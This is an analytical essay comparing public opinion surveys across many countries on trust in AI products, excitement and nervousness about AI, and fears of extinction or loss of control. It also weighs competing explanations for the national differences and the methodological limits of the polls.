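The polling firm Morning Consult asks people whether they trust particular brands "to do the right thing". *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) uses these surveys to compare net trust in ChatGPT across 28 countries. Net trust is the share of people who trust the brand minus the share who distrust it. Asking about one well-known product is less vague than asking about AI in general, but people may be judging the company behind it.

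Net trust was positive everywhere, ranging from 3 in Canada to 80 in Nigeria. The United States scored 18, Britain 11 and Australia 7. The four English-speaking countries averaged about 10, roughly 30 points below the average for the rest.

On this measure, the Anglosphere is the least trusting part of the rich world, but other rich countries are also wary. The figures therefore don't really support Laughlin's conclusion that distrust is "almost entirely concentrated" in the English-speaking developed world. The Netherlands and Sweden scored 10 and 11, about the same as Britain and lower than the United States. France, Germany, Italy and Japan all scored between 20 and 22. The six Western European countries outside Britain averaged about 20, which was 10 points above the Anglosphere and more than 30 points below the averages for Africa and South America.

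The changes over time fit the Anglosphere account better. Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT rose in 12 of the 15 countries for which Morning Consult reports a trend, including by 11 points in Indonesia and 10 in India. It fell only in the United States (by 1 point), Canada (3) and Australia (7).

Two results complicate the idea that English speakers are simply turning against AI. Trust in ChatGPT rose by 5 points in Britain, about as much as in France and Germany. Trust in Gemini, Google's competing product, rose in all 15 countries, including by 6 points in the United States.

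Over roughly the same year, Britons came to trust ChatGPT more but became less excited about AI products, which suggests that these measures are not interchangeable.

### Whether the divide is about Asia or income

Two common explanations of the global pattern are that Asians are more optimistic about AI than other people, and that people in poorer countries are more optimistic than people in richer ones. These are easy to confuse because many of the enthusiastic countries are both Asian and poorer than the West. Japan, South Korea and Singapore help to separate the explanations because they are Asian and rich.

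In the Ipsos survey, 74% of people were excited in South Korea, 61% in Singapore and 47% in Japan. The average for these three rich Asian countries was 61%, which falls between the 35% average for the five rich Western countries in the table and the 77% average for China, India, Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. This suggests that income and being Asian both help explain the differences between countries.

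Three countries are a small basis for an average, though, and Japan and South Korea differ from each other almost as much as the groups do. Japan is much closer to Germany than to China on excitement, and it is less nervous than either. Lack of awareness doesn't explain these results, since 53% of Japanese respondents in Pew's 2025 survey had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share in any country. Use is also growing quickly. ChatGPT and Gemini each gained about 16 points in their share of Japanese users in the year to April 2026, and trust in both rose.

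South Koreans are relatively excited about AI but pessimistic about its effect on work. Only 14% expected AI to improve the job market, and 55% expected it to make the job market worse. The British figures were almost identical (14% and 56%), even though South Koreans were two and a half times as likely to be excited. In Pew's 2026 survey, according to АПН, South Korea tied with Australia for the largest share of people expecting AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, at 76%. It also had the largest share expecting a wider gap between rich and poor, at 54%.

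South Korea is usually counted among the countries optimistic about AI, and its people do report high excitement, but they worry about jobs at levels similar to those in English-speaking countries. High excitement in a country therefore doesn't rule out serious fear of a particular outcome, presumably including catastrophe.

Singaporeans are about as nervous about AI as people in the English-speaking countries, and twice as excited about it as Britons. English is the language of Singapore's schools and government, so their excitement is weak evidence against the idea that reading about AI in English is enough to make people dislike it.

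Income explains countries' trust in ChatGPT better than region does. Among the 13 middle-income countries on Morning Consult's list, average net trust was 55 in the five Asian countries and 53 in the other eight. Turkey had the lowest score of the 13, at 39, and only two of the 15 high-income countries, Saudi Arabia and South Korea, scored higher than that.

A University of Melbourne survey of employees, described by Stanford HAI, found a similar pattern among 48,340 people in 47 countries. Trust in AI at work was highest in emerging economies and between 40% and 48% in most of North America and Europe. The differences between countries remained after the researchers accounted for age and education. But trust was also high in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are both rich, so income can't fully explain the differences here either.

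People in poorer countries are almost as likely as people in richer ones to be mainly concerned about AI, even though they trust AI products more and, at least in Asia, are more excited about it. Among people who answered Pew's 2025 question, an average of 35% were mainly concerned in the nine middle-income countries and 37% in the sixteen high-income ones.

Concern averaged 26% in the four Asian countries in Pew's survey, compared with 39% in the other countries. But nervousness averaged 51% in the six Asian countries in the Ipsos table, one point above the average for all 32 countries. Pew asked whether concern or excitement was stronger, so a public that is both excited and nervous shows up as relatively unconcerned.

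### Left and right in other countries

Evidence on whether AI divides left from right is much scarcer outside the United States. The most direct evidence comes from Mandate, a polling company that surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. Social Europe reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already having negative effects on society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found a similar divide in another set of nine countries.

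As many as 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain saw AI as harmful, while comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain mostly gave positive or neutral answers. Social Europe calls left-wing hostility to AI "distinctly Anglo-American" and argues that country matters more than ideology.

The second claim is probably right. The gap between Americans as a whole and continental Europeans was 15 points, while the most hostile progressive group was only 7 points above the American average. The first claim has weaker support. The article gives no figures for right-wing voters, so the gap between left and right can't be calculated for any country. It doesn't cover the left in Germany, France or Italy. It is also an advocacy piece that urges European progressives not to import a culture war over AI.

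Neutral answers weaken the contrast further. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% of people were neutral or didn't know. If the share was similar across the seven European countries, and 35% were negative, then only a little over 20% were positive, and continental Europeans with an opinion still leaned negative. A left that is mostly neutral may not have decided yet, and could later come to share the American left's view.

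Pew has the better samples, but *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) doesn't compare left with right. It compares people by age, gender, education, internet use and awareness of AI.

Pew found wide ideological gaps in whom people trust to regulate AI. In 15 countries, people on the right were more likely than people on the left to trust the United States to do it. The widest gap was 38 points in Australia, where 53% of the right and 15% of the left trusted the United States. The gap was 25 points between American conservatives and liberals, and 24 points in Spain (45% and 21%).

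Australians on the left and right probably don't disagree that much about the technical competence of American regulators. Most of these interviews took place in the first months of Donald Trump's second term, and in every other country surveyed, people with a favorable view of the United States had more trust in it to regulate AI. When Pew asked about the European Union, the ideological gap was often reversed. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 61% on the right. In Germany, 43% of people with a favorable view of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU, compared with 78% of those with an unfavorable view.

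People also judge their government's ability to regulate AI partly by whether they support that government. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party had more trust in their country to regulate AI than other people did. American views of AI regulation shifted in the same way when Trump replaced Biden, so at least this form of partisanship is common outside the United States.

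## Surveys across countries that ask about human extinction

General sentiment polls can't show whether fear of catastrophe is also strongest among English speakers. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), the top concerns about AI are misinformation, lost jobs and data privacy, and fewer people worry about threats to human civilization. To find out, pollsters have to ask people in many countries about catastrophe, which they have rarely done.

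Ready Research's database *AI Public Opinion Polling* shows how rarely surveys ask about human extinction. By August 2025 it held 1,785 poll questions from 50 countries, about half of them sorted into 37 groups of similar questions. The table compares the four groups about catastrophe with the database's two largest groups, which are about general sentiment.

| Group of questions | Questions | Countries | Agreement |
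|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about extinction from AI | 3 | 1 | 54% |
| Perceived risk of extinction from AI | 5 | 2 | 28% |
| Concern about extinction or catastrophic risk | 13 | 10 | 49% |
| Concern about superintelligence and loss of control | 12 | 10 | 62% |
| Feelings about AI in general | 161 | 37 | 50% |
| AI's risks weighed against its benefits | 124 | 37 | 54% |

The four catastrophe groups contain 33 questions, less than 2% of the database. Of the two groups about extinction alone, one covers a single country and the other covers two, far too few to test a claim about the West or the English-speaking world. The two broader groups cover ten countries each. But if the database counts each country's version of a question separately, pollsters asked only one such question in most of those countries, which is too few to show a trend.

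Agreement also varies a lot between the groups of questions, at 28% for those about the risk of extinction and 62% for those about superintelligence or loss of control. If pollsters asked about loss of control in one country and extinction in another, the first public would seem about twice as worried even if both felt the same. Comparisons between countries are safe only when people answered the same question, or nearly the same one.

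### AI among the likeliest causes of extinction

In August 2025, YouGov surveyed nine Western countries, four of them English-speaking (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) and five in Western Europe (Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). The survey asked about both AI in general and the causes of human extinction, so its results can show whether the same countries stand out on both.

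The English-speaking countries did stand out in their views on AI in general. YouGov found that only 25–28% of people in each of them thought AI's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 49% in Spain and 42% in Denmark. Between 31% and 36% thought the opposite, compared with 14–27% in the Western European countries. Views differed most on job security, where the net score (positive answers minus negative ones) was −56 in Britain, +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain.

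YouGov asked people in nine countries to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. In each country, between 9% and 16% picked robots or AI, while between 53% and 65% picked nuclear war. The United States had the highest share picking robots or AI, or tied for the highest, at 16%. YouGov points out a pattern among English-speaking countries on nearly every other subject in its article, but not on this one.

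Any such pattern would have to be small, because the whole range is only 7 points. On whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, the range was 24 points. Some of the 7 points is also likely to be chance. The weights in YouGov's American results imply a design effect of about 1.7, which reduces the 1,128 respondents to an effective sample of about 650. If the other eight samples were similar, and the true share was 12.5% everywhere, the standard error of each country's figure would be

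√(0.125 × 0.875 / 650) ≈ 1.3 points

Even if opinion were identical in all nine countries, sampling error would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest results, because nine random draws from a bell curve typically span about three standard errors. The real differences between these countries are therefore probably smaller than 7 points.

The share of people who chose AI varied more between groups of Americans than between the nine countries. Among Americans, 21% of adults under 30 chose AI, compared with 11% of those 65 and older. In the Northeast 25% chose it, compared with 11% in the West, although the regional groups had only 200 and 261 respondents.

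The limit of three choices probably wasn't the main reason so few Americans chose AI. Those who gave an answer picked about 2.3 causes on average, which means many of them could have added AI but didn't.

In Britain, YouGov has asked the question for much longer. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that the share of Britons choosing AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023, after AI experts had publicly warned of extinction. Two years later it was at most 16%, the top of the nine-country range. The British share jumped around the time of the warnings and then stopped rising. Ipsos's averages for nervousness followed a similar path.

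### People who name AI without a list

The Existential Risk Observatory asks an open question, without a list that would remind respondents that AI is a possible answer. Otto, who reported the group's earlier results, found that the share of Americans naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024. It reached 24% in the next round and 34% in the 2026 update.

The share has grown almost fivefold, while the share of Americans *concerned* about extinction from AI in YouGov's series was about the same in spring 2026 as in 2023. More people now think of AI when they think of extinction, but they don't seem more worried about it. Because of this rise, the date of a survey can matter as much as the place when comparing countries.

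Otto calls the method rough. Some participants didn't take every question seriously, and some contradicted themselves. With 300 people in a round, the 24% also has a margin of error of about 5 points. Otto trusts the upward trend more than any single figure, which seems right, since careless answers would affect every round.

Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, report that about 11% of Dutch respondents and 7% of Americans named AI in the Observatory's early work. If the Dutch sample was also about 300 people, the margin of error on that gap is between 4 and 5 points, so the true shares may well have been the same. Still, this is a rare comparison of unprompted answers from an English-speaking country and another one, and the share naming AI wasn't higher in the English-speaking country.

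Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults a similar question between July 31 and August 2, 2024, for Rethink Priorities. They had a language model sort the answers into categories and then checked its work by hand. An estimated 9% of Britons named AI, about as many as named natural disasters (10%). Far more named climate change (58%), nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction (42%) or a pandemic (37%).

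The fair American comparison is the 15% from April 2024, not the later, higher figures. The gap is then 6 points, with a margin of error of just over 4, so Americans may have been more likely than Britons to think of AI. But differences in method could also explain the gap. Elsey and Moss weighted their sample to match the British public on age, education, vote and other traits, while Otto describes no weighting. Elsey and Moss also asked for the causes *most likely* to lead to extinction, whereas the Observatory asked what *could potentially* cause it, which leaves more room for remote possibilities.

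The American participants, who were all recruited through the paid-survey website Prolific, were probably more aware of AI than the American public. In one round, 24% of them named AI unaided, while only 16% of YouGov's American sample picked it from a list in August 2025. A list should raise the figure. In Britain, 17% picked AI from YouGov's list in 2023, and only 9% named it unaided a year later. The Observatory's looser wording may explain part of the American gap, but people who take online surveys in their spare time are also likely to hear more about AI than most.

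Elsey and Moss suggest two reasons why more people choose AI when a survey lists it as a possible cause of extinction. Some people may never have thought of AI causing extinction but find it plausible when they see it listed. Others may have thought of it but worry that saying so would look silly, and a list makes it an acceptable answer. If the second reason matters much, open questions will understate fear of AI most in places where the idea sounds foolish.

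Elsey and Moss found a political difference that resembles one in the United States. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, even though the party's manifesto didn't raise concerns about it. Elsey and Moss treat the result cautiously, noting that Reform voters were much less likely to name climate change, which left many of them room to name something else, as it did for Republicans on YouGov's list.

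### Australians' estimates of the odds

In early 2024, Australians rated human extinction from AI as more likely than Americans had the year before. Researchers at the University of Queensland and a partner organization surveyed 1,141 Australian adults online between January 18 and February 5, and used census data to adjust the results to the whole population. About one in three thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within the next 50 years. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 22% of Americans thought so.

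A gap of about 11 points is too large to be sampling error alone. The American figure may have been higher by early 2024, but probably not by that much, because concern in YouGov's series fell that year. Even in 2026, only 27% of the American voters in Jain's poll called extinction from AI likely. If both estimates are roughly right, two English-speaking countries differed by more than the range in YouGov's nine-country ranking, although the types of question differed.

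The Australians also ranked AI as the third most likely cause of extinction, behind nuclear war and climate change but ahead of a pandemic or an asteroid. When they chose three priorities for their government on AI, they most often picked preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes". At least a quarter picked preventing human extinction.

Despite these fears, Australians didn't generally reject AI. Four in ten supported its development and three in ten opposed it. Four in ten expected it to do more good than harm, and the same share expected more harm than good. Many people evidently didn't oppose AI even though they thought it was moderately likely to cause extinction. Either they thought governments could prevent that, or they hadn't connected the two answers.

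The survey may have made Australians seem more afraid of AI than they usually are. It was entirely about AI's risks, and respondents had to consider 14 possible bad outcomes, including cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and AI acting against human values. This could have made their estimates more pessimistic, though YouGov found no such effect when it reordered its American questionnaire in 2023. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund funded the survey, and many effective altruists rank AI among the greatest threats to humanity.

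About 8 in 10 Australians agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their agreement is a weak measure of how worried they were, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could easily agree, and because well-known experts had backed the statement.

A newer Australian poll suggests that people worry most about more ordinary problems. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that 46% of Australians in February 2026 thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and almost two-thirds thought AI was moving too fast. Their main concerns were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. The campaign wants stricter rules for AI, so it had no obvious reason to play down fear of catastrophe.

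### Students at two Chinese universities

People in China are enthusiastic about AI in general surveys, which makes the country the hardest test of the claim that fear of AI catastrophe is universal. The most detailed evidence on catastrophe there comes from Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, who questioned 518 students at Peking University and 510 at Tsinghua University in April 2024. Both universities are in Beijing, and they are the country's top two.

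Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7% disagreed. Seventeen percent agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, 64% disagreed and 19% were neutral or unsure. When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI with goals that don't match human ones came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics.

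The last-place ranking is weaker evidence that China differs from other countries than it seems. Corvino and Li point out that Rethink Priorities got the same result from American adults in 2023 with a nearly identical question. On this question, the students' answers were closer to Americans' answers than Australians' were.

The 17% is more informative, but its distance from the American figure depends on which US survey is used. Corvino and Li use YouGov's April 2023 poll, in which 44% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least somewhat likely, a gap of 27 points. The gap is only 5 points with Rethink Priorities' survey, in which 22% of Americans thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years. YouGov's question is the closer match because, like the Chinese one, it had no deadline. The Chinese wording should also have been easier to agree with, since a threat is milder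 than extinction. The students therefore seem to have been considerably less afraid than the American public.

However, when asked to rank the risks of AI itself, the students gave existential risk the second-largest number of first-place votes, after surveillance or loss of privacy (27%). When Corvino and Li counted the lower places too, it came third, after surveillance and misinformation. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, by contrast, Americans worried less about extinction than about any of the fifteen other results of AI on the list. The comparison is loose because YouGov asked about each result separately while the students ranked theirs, but it suggests that Chinese students may see extinction as one of the more serious things AI could cause, even though few of them expect it.

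The students were also somewhat more worried than Americans about AI's effects on their daily lives. About 49% of them worried little or not at all, compared with 72% of American adults in the Rethink Priorities survey a year earlier. We would not expect this if Chinese people were simply calm about AI.

Of the students, 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43% opposed it. In 2023 polls, between 51% and 61% of Americans had supported a pause. The students were probably not unusual in China on this point. The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organization, had found similar support in another Chinese sample, where 27% wanted to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 and about 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. People who oppose a pause may still be afraid of AI but want a different remedy. About 85% of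 the students thought the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

Corvino and Li say that these students don't represent the Chinese public. They are young, highly educated people in the capital, and many can expect to benefit from a technology their universities are helping to build. About 60% of respondents were men, who were more optimistic than the women (83% versus 76% expected more good than harm). Views also differed by university, with students at Tsinghua, which focuses more on science, less likely than those at Peking University to believe that AI would ever surpass human intelligence.

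The way Corvino and Li recruited students adds another problem. They advertised on each university's private online forum, so students chose whether to take part, and participants had to give a WeChat account name to collect a small payment. People who know their answers could be traced may give the ones they think the authorities prefer. Corvino and Li consider this a risk mainly for the questions on regulation and cooperation with the United States. But the Chinese leadership also presents AI as central to the country's future, so students may also have felt safer expressing optimism.

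Comparing the students with students at top American universities would better test whether these views are distinctively Chinese. A comparison with the whole American public mixes the effect of nationality with those of age, education and career prospects.

### Loss of control in richer and poorer countries

Loss of human control is a broader danger than extinction, and pollsters have asked about it in more places. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* uses a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). The paper reports that concern about loss of control is around 60% in various polls, including this one, with no sign of a rise over time. This is close to the 62% in the database's ten-country group.

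In the same survey, AI ranked low among public problems, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. People in these five countries may therefore be concerned about losing control of AI but give it little priority, as American voters do.

Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* reports that 51% of people had confidence in AI built for a specific task, such as translation or filtering spam, but that confidence fell when the question mentioned "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence". The magazine reports this fall only for the world as a whole. Its regional figures are for trust in AI generally, which was about three-quarters in the Middle East and Africa and less than a third in North America and Western Europe. They don't show whether the mention of superintelligence lowers confidence as sharply in the more trusting regions.

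In 2026, Public First, the London firm that ran Politico's September poll, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry.

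This concern can't have come only from English-speaking countries. The United States, Britain and Canada made up three of the 15 countries, or about a fifth of the sample if each country had the same number of respondents. Let E be the share naming AI in those three countries and R the share in the other twelve. Taking "just over a third" as 34%,

0.2E + 0.8R = 34%

If half of the Americans, Britons and Canadians named AI, 30% of everyone else did. Even if all three countries' respondents had named it, about 17% of everyone else would have too. The calculation is less informative about the West as a whole, because adding France, Germany and Poland brings the Western share of the sample to 40%. If half of Westerners named AI, about 23% of respondents in the other nine countries did.

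The most common fears included job losses, loss of human control over advanced AI, and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents expressed a fear of catastrophe in their own words, describing AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. Most countries in the sample were outside the West, but the published findings don't break these answers down by country, so most of them could have come from Westerners.

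The poll's country rankings are based on whether people think AI will make society better or worse. Zhang and Johnson report that the United States and Canada had the most negative balance, followed by France, Britain and Germany, so even on general sentiment, English-speaking Britain was less negative than France. Nigeria had the most positive balance, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* adds that American sentiment about AI fell from strongly positive to barely positive in two years, while Asian and emerging markets stayed far more optimistic.

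These rankings again measure general sentiment. Pollsters have almost never asked people in Africa, Latin America and most of Asia whether they fear human extinction from AI.

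## Why countries answer differently

Researchers have offered five main reasons why people in some countries are more positive about AI than people in others: they trust their government to regulate it, they have seen technology bring rapid growth, they want change more than they fear it, they know AI tools better, or they read fewer English-language warnings about AI. Almost all the evidence is about general sentiment, because few pollsters have asked people outside the West about catastrophe. Some of the differences may also come from the polls, which reach different kinds of people in different countries and use questions that don't mean quite the same thing everywhere.

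### Trust in government

Ipsos (2025) asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Only 31% of Americans did, the lowest share in any country surveyed, and Ipsos suggested that this could explain some of their nervousness about AI. The table shows nine of the countries.

| Country | Trust the government to regulate AI | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|---|
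| Singapore | 81% | 67% | 58% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 80% | 43% |
| India | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Poland | 61% | 49% | 40% |
| South Korea | 46% | 69% | 40% |
| Australia | 46% | 40% | 67% |
| Britain | 39% | 37% | 61% |
| Japan | 32% | 46% | 29% |
| United States | 31% | 38% | 64% |

Across all 30 countries, trust in government on AI correlates strongly with excitement (about 0.7) but hardly at all with nervousness (0.04). Leaving out Japan, the most unusual country, changes the correlation with nervousness only to about −0.15. Trust may therefore help explain why some publics are excited, but it does little to explain nervousness, which is closer to fear of catastrophe. The Japanese trust their government on AI about as little as Americans do but are less than half as likely to be nervous. Singaporeans trust theirs the most, yet a majority of them are nervous.

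Pew has looked for the same link among individuals. In 19 of 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than those who were mainly concerned to trust their country to regulate it (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). In Greece the difference was 35 points. This is better evidence than a comparison of national averages, but it doesn't show whether the excitement or the trust came first. People who like AI may assume that regulating it will be easy. Answers about trust also partly reflect whether people support the governing party.

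Trust in regulation does not easily explain Australia's answers either. About two-thirds of Australians told Pew they trusted their country to regulate AI, yet Australia was among the most concerned countries in the same survey.

### Growth and the wish for change

Ipsos found economic optimism a more persuasive explanation, since the countries most excited about AI tend to be those where people expect it to help the economy. But expecting AI to help the economy is already a favorable opinion of AI, so it would go together with excitement whatever the cause. Ipsos also checked whether younger populations were more excited and found that a country's median age didn't explain the pattern.

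One explanation is that people in different countries have had different experiences with new technology. China had no high-speed rail in 2003 and 50,000 kilometers of it in 2025, and many Chinese people who had never held a bank card went straight from cash to paying by phone, according to a 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk. People who have seen new technology improve their lives that fast have good reason to expect further improvements.

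The link between economic growth and excitement about AI doesn't hold in Ireland or South Africa. Ireland's economy has grown faster than almost any other in Western Europe since the 1990s, largely because of foreign technology and drug companies, but 64% of Irish people were nervous about AI products in 2025 and 41% were excited. Income per person in South Africa has hardly grown since the early 2010s, but 61% of people there were excited and 47% were nervous.

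Ipsos analysts have also distinguished publics that want to protect the status quo from publics that want to change it. People in rich countries have secure jobs and good public services to lose, while people in poorer countries may welcome disruption. This fits the broad contrast between Canada and Indonesia, for example, but the United States is harder to explain. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* attributes American pessimism partly to widespread distrust of the system and a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". People who believe that ought to want change. They might still oppose AI if they expect it to make the rich and powerful stronger, but then a general desire for change doesn't predict their view, which depends on who they think will benefit.

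Evidence from individuals also counts against the status quo explanation. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyzed World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. In a group of ten mostly rich countries, people with more education, money and professional standing were more likely to call AI good, after controlling for their other values. If the status quo explanation were right, they should have been the wariest, because they have the most invested in the way things are.

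### Familiarity with AI and warnings in English

Familiarity matches the figures for excitement more closely than any other explanation. Ipsos asked people whether they knew which products and services use AI, and the share who said they did has a correlation of 0.95 with excitement across the 30 countries. Familiarity may make people more excited about AI, but people who like AI probably also learn more about it.

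A match that close is also suspicious. On this question, 65% of Indians and only 38% of Japanese claimed to know which products use AI. The order reversed when Pew Research Center asked how much people had heard about AI. Around half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. The difference between hearing about AI and being able to name a product that uses it hardly explains why India and Japan changed places. Much of the 0.95 probably reflects who took part and how readily people in each country agree with a statement.

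The Netherlands is a clear exception to the familiarity explanation. Three-quarters of Dutch respondents said they had a good understanding of what AI is, a larger share than in India or South Korea, but only 39% were excited about it. Familiarity may not reduce fear of catastrophe either. In their review, Dreksler and colleagues conclude that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it but can also be more concerned about particular risks. This is consistent with YouGov's 2023 finding that frequent users worried more than non-users about AI ending humanity.

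The last of the five explanations is exposure to news in English. Most of the best-known AI companies are American, and when their leaders or researchers warn of disaster, they usually do so in English. In 2025 the six most nervous countries in the Ipsos survey were Australia, India, Canada, the United States, Ireland and Britain. English is the main language in five of them, and in India it is the language of much higher education and business.

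South Africa also counts against this explanation. English dominates its business and national media, but fewer than half of its people were nervous. A bigger problem is that warnings about extinction should affect beliefs about extinction most, yet in YouGov's nine-country survey, the English-speaking countries stood out on general sentiment, especially about jobs, and not on extinction. English-language media could still have made people more pessimistic about work, but then warnings of catastrophe would not be the reason.

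Nobody seems to have measured how many warnings of AI catastrophe people in different countries see. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi showed that headlines about existential threats have a small immediate effect on British and American readers. Differences in exposure to these warnings could therefore help explain why countries answer differently, but the experiments don't show that they do.

### What thirty averages can't show

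The explanations based on trust, economic outlook, the status quo and familiarity rest mainly on comparisons of about 30 national averages. The explanation based on English-language news rests on even fewer, because the Anglosphere has only half a dozen countries, and those countries have much more in common than a language.

Thirty country averages are too few to separate overlapping explanations. People in Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand are on average poorer than Westerners, trust their governments more on AI, and are more likely to say they know which products use it. Any one of these traits will correlate with excitement about AI, even if another is the real cause. Neighboring countries also influence one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated countries would.

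A more basic problem is that a pattern among countries can be absent or reversed among the people in them. Statisticians call assuming otherwise the ecological fallacy. For example, Flanders and Nungsari sorted their 24 countries into three groups by people's values, without using their opinions of AI. The group of Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco had the least faith that science and technology make the world better, but the highest share of people calling AI good for humanity. From those averages, one might conclude that faith in science makes people think less of AI.

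Among individuals, unlike among countries, stronger faith in science usually goes with a more favorable view of AI. In the group of ten mostly rich countries, a person whose faith in science was one standard deviation higher was about 14 points more likely to call AI good. In a second group of ten, mostly in Africa and Latin America, the difference was about 8 points. In the four-country group, the link was slightly negative and too uncertain to interpret. Unusually strong belief in science does not explain AI's popularity in Bangladesh and Morocco.

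National averages also leave out most of the variation in opinion. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and influences on public opinion about artificial intelligence*, found that differences between 20 economies accounted for only 5–7% of the variance in people's opinions of AI. The share isn't much larger for the excitement figures in the Ipsos survey, even though they run from 31% in Canada to 80% in Indonesia. The variance of the 30 national shares is about 0.020. If 52% of all respondents are excited, the total variance among individuals is 0.52 × 0.48, or 0.25. Then

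0.020 / 0.25 = 8%

so about 92% of the variation is among people living in the same country.

Dong and Conway started from individuals, surveying 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI in six occupations, including doctors, judges and care workers. People feared AI in a job when they thought the work needed psychological traits, such as warmth, that AI couldn't have. As the researchers had predicted, countries differed in their fears according to how their people saw the jobs and AI's potential. Their explanation is about AI at work, though, and may not apply to fear of extinction.

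### Fear of being left behind

The essay in Asterisk questions whether high scores in China mean enthusiasm. It describes the late 1990s, when the government closed or restructured state enterprises and more than 24 million workers lost their jobs. In one district of Shenyang, an industrial city in the northeast, half of 300,000 workers were laid off. These workers often also lost their housing, medical care and social circle, which their employer had provided. Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001.

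Some people got rich while others were ruined, and many concluded that those left behind had only themselves to blame. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes the result as a "last bus" mentality, a fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will miss everything. The essay argues that this fear persisted after the layoffs and shifted from one opportunity to the next. Around 2000 people feared missing out on learning English, and in the late 2010s on learning to code. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses.

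On this view, people may take up a technology because they are afraid of it. Someone who expects AI to destroy their job and believes nobody will help them has a strong reason to master it quickly. They may also sincerely tell a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, just as someone might call English beneficial because employers demand it. Questions about trust are also ambiguous, because "trust" could mean confidence in what AI produces or a belief that it offers an opportunity too important to miss. Enthusiastic and frightened people can therefore give the same answers to these questions.

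Surveys by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, provide some support. *Cognition and Empowerment* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) compares 4,000 urban internet users surveyed in July 2019 with 5,000 surveyed in July 2023. Optimism about AI fell, while worry about its harms rose by nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Reported anxiety about not keeping up with technology also rose significantly, and more than 60% said they were actively learning about AI.

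But anxiety about falling behind was higher among people over 35 and those without a degree, while younger people and graduates used and studied AI more. If fear were the main reason for adopting AI, the more anxious groups would probably use and study it more, unless they lacked the time or schooling to do so.

Another, simpler possibility, which the essay partly concedes, is that many people in China have gained a great deal from technology and expect to gain more. If someone got richer during the reforms, and phones and fast trains then made their daily life easier, that experience could explain why they like AI without any hidden fear. Reported benefits also differ between countries. In the Ipsos comparison, 49% of American workers said AI had saved them time at work, below the 32-country average of 62%.

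The essay argues convincingly that the usual survey questions don't distinguish hope from fear, but it doesn't show how much of China's enthusiasm is fear. It also doesn't explain why Indonesians and Malaysians, who didn't go through China's mass layoffs from state industry, are about as enthusiastic. A pollster could learn more by asking people whether they would still use AI if nobody around them did. Even then, a person could easily fear losing their livelihood without fearing that AI will end humanity, or the reverse.

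### Who takes part in the surveys

Ipsos mostly surveys people online. The company says in its methodology notes that its samples in South Africa, Turkey and much of Latin America and Southeast Asia are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and that the results there should be read as the views of the more "connected" part of the public. The Indian sample covers only urban areas. Ipsos considers its samples in the United States, Japan and most of Western Europe representative of adults under 75.

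Online surveys probably make poorer countries look keener on AI than they are. Flanders and Nungsari found that people with a university education and people who use email tended to view AI favorably, and both groups are over-represented in online samples. Online surveys also miss most people who have never heard of AI. In Indonesia, 91% of Ipsos's respondents said they had a good understanding of AI, but the World Values Survey, which draws national samples, found enough Indonesians who hadn't heard of it that Flanders and Nungsari caution against reading much into the opinions of the rest.

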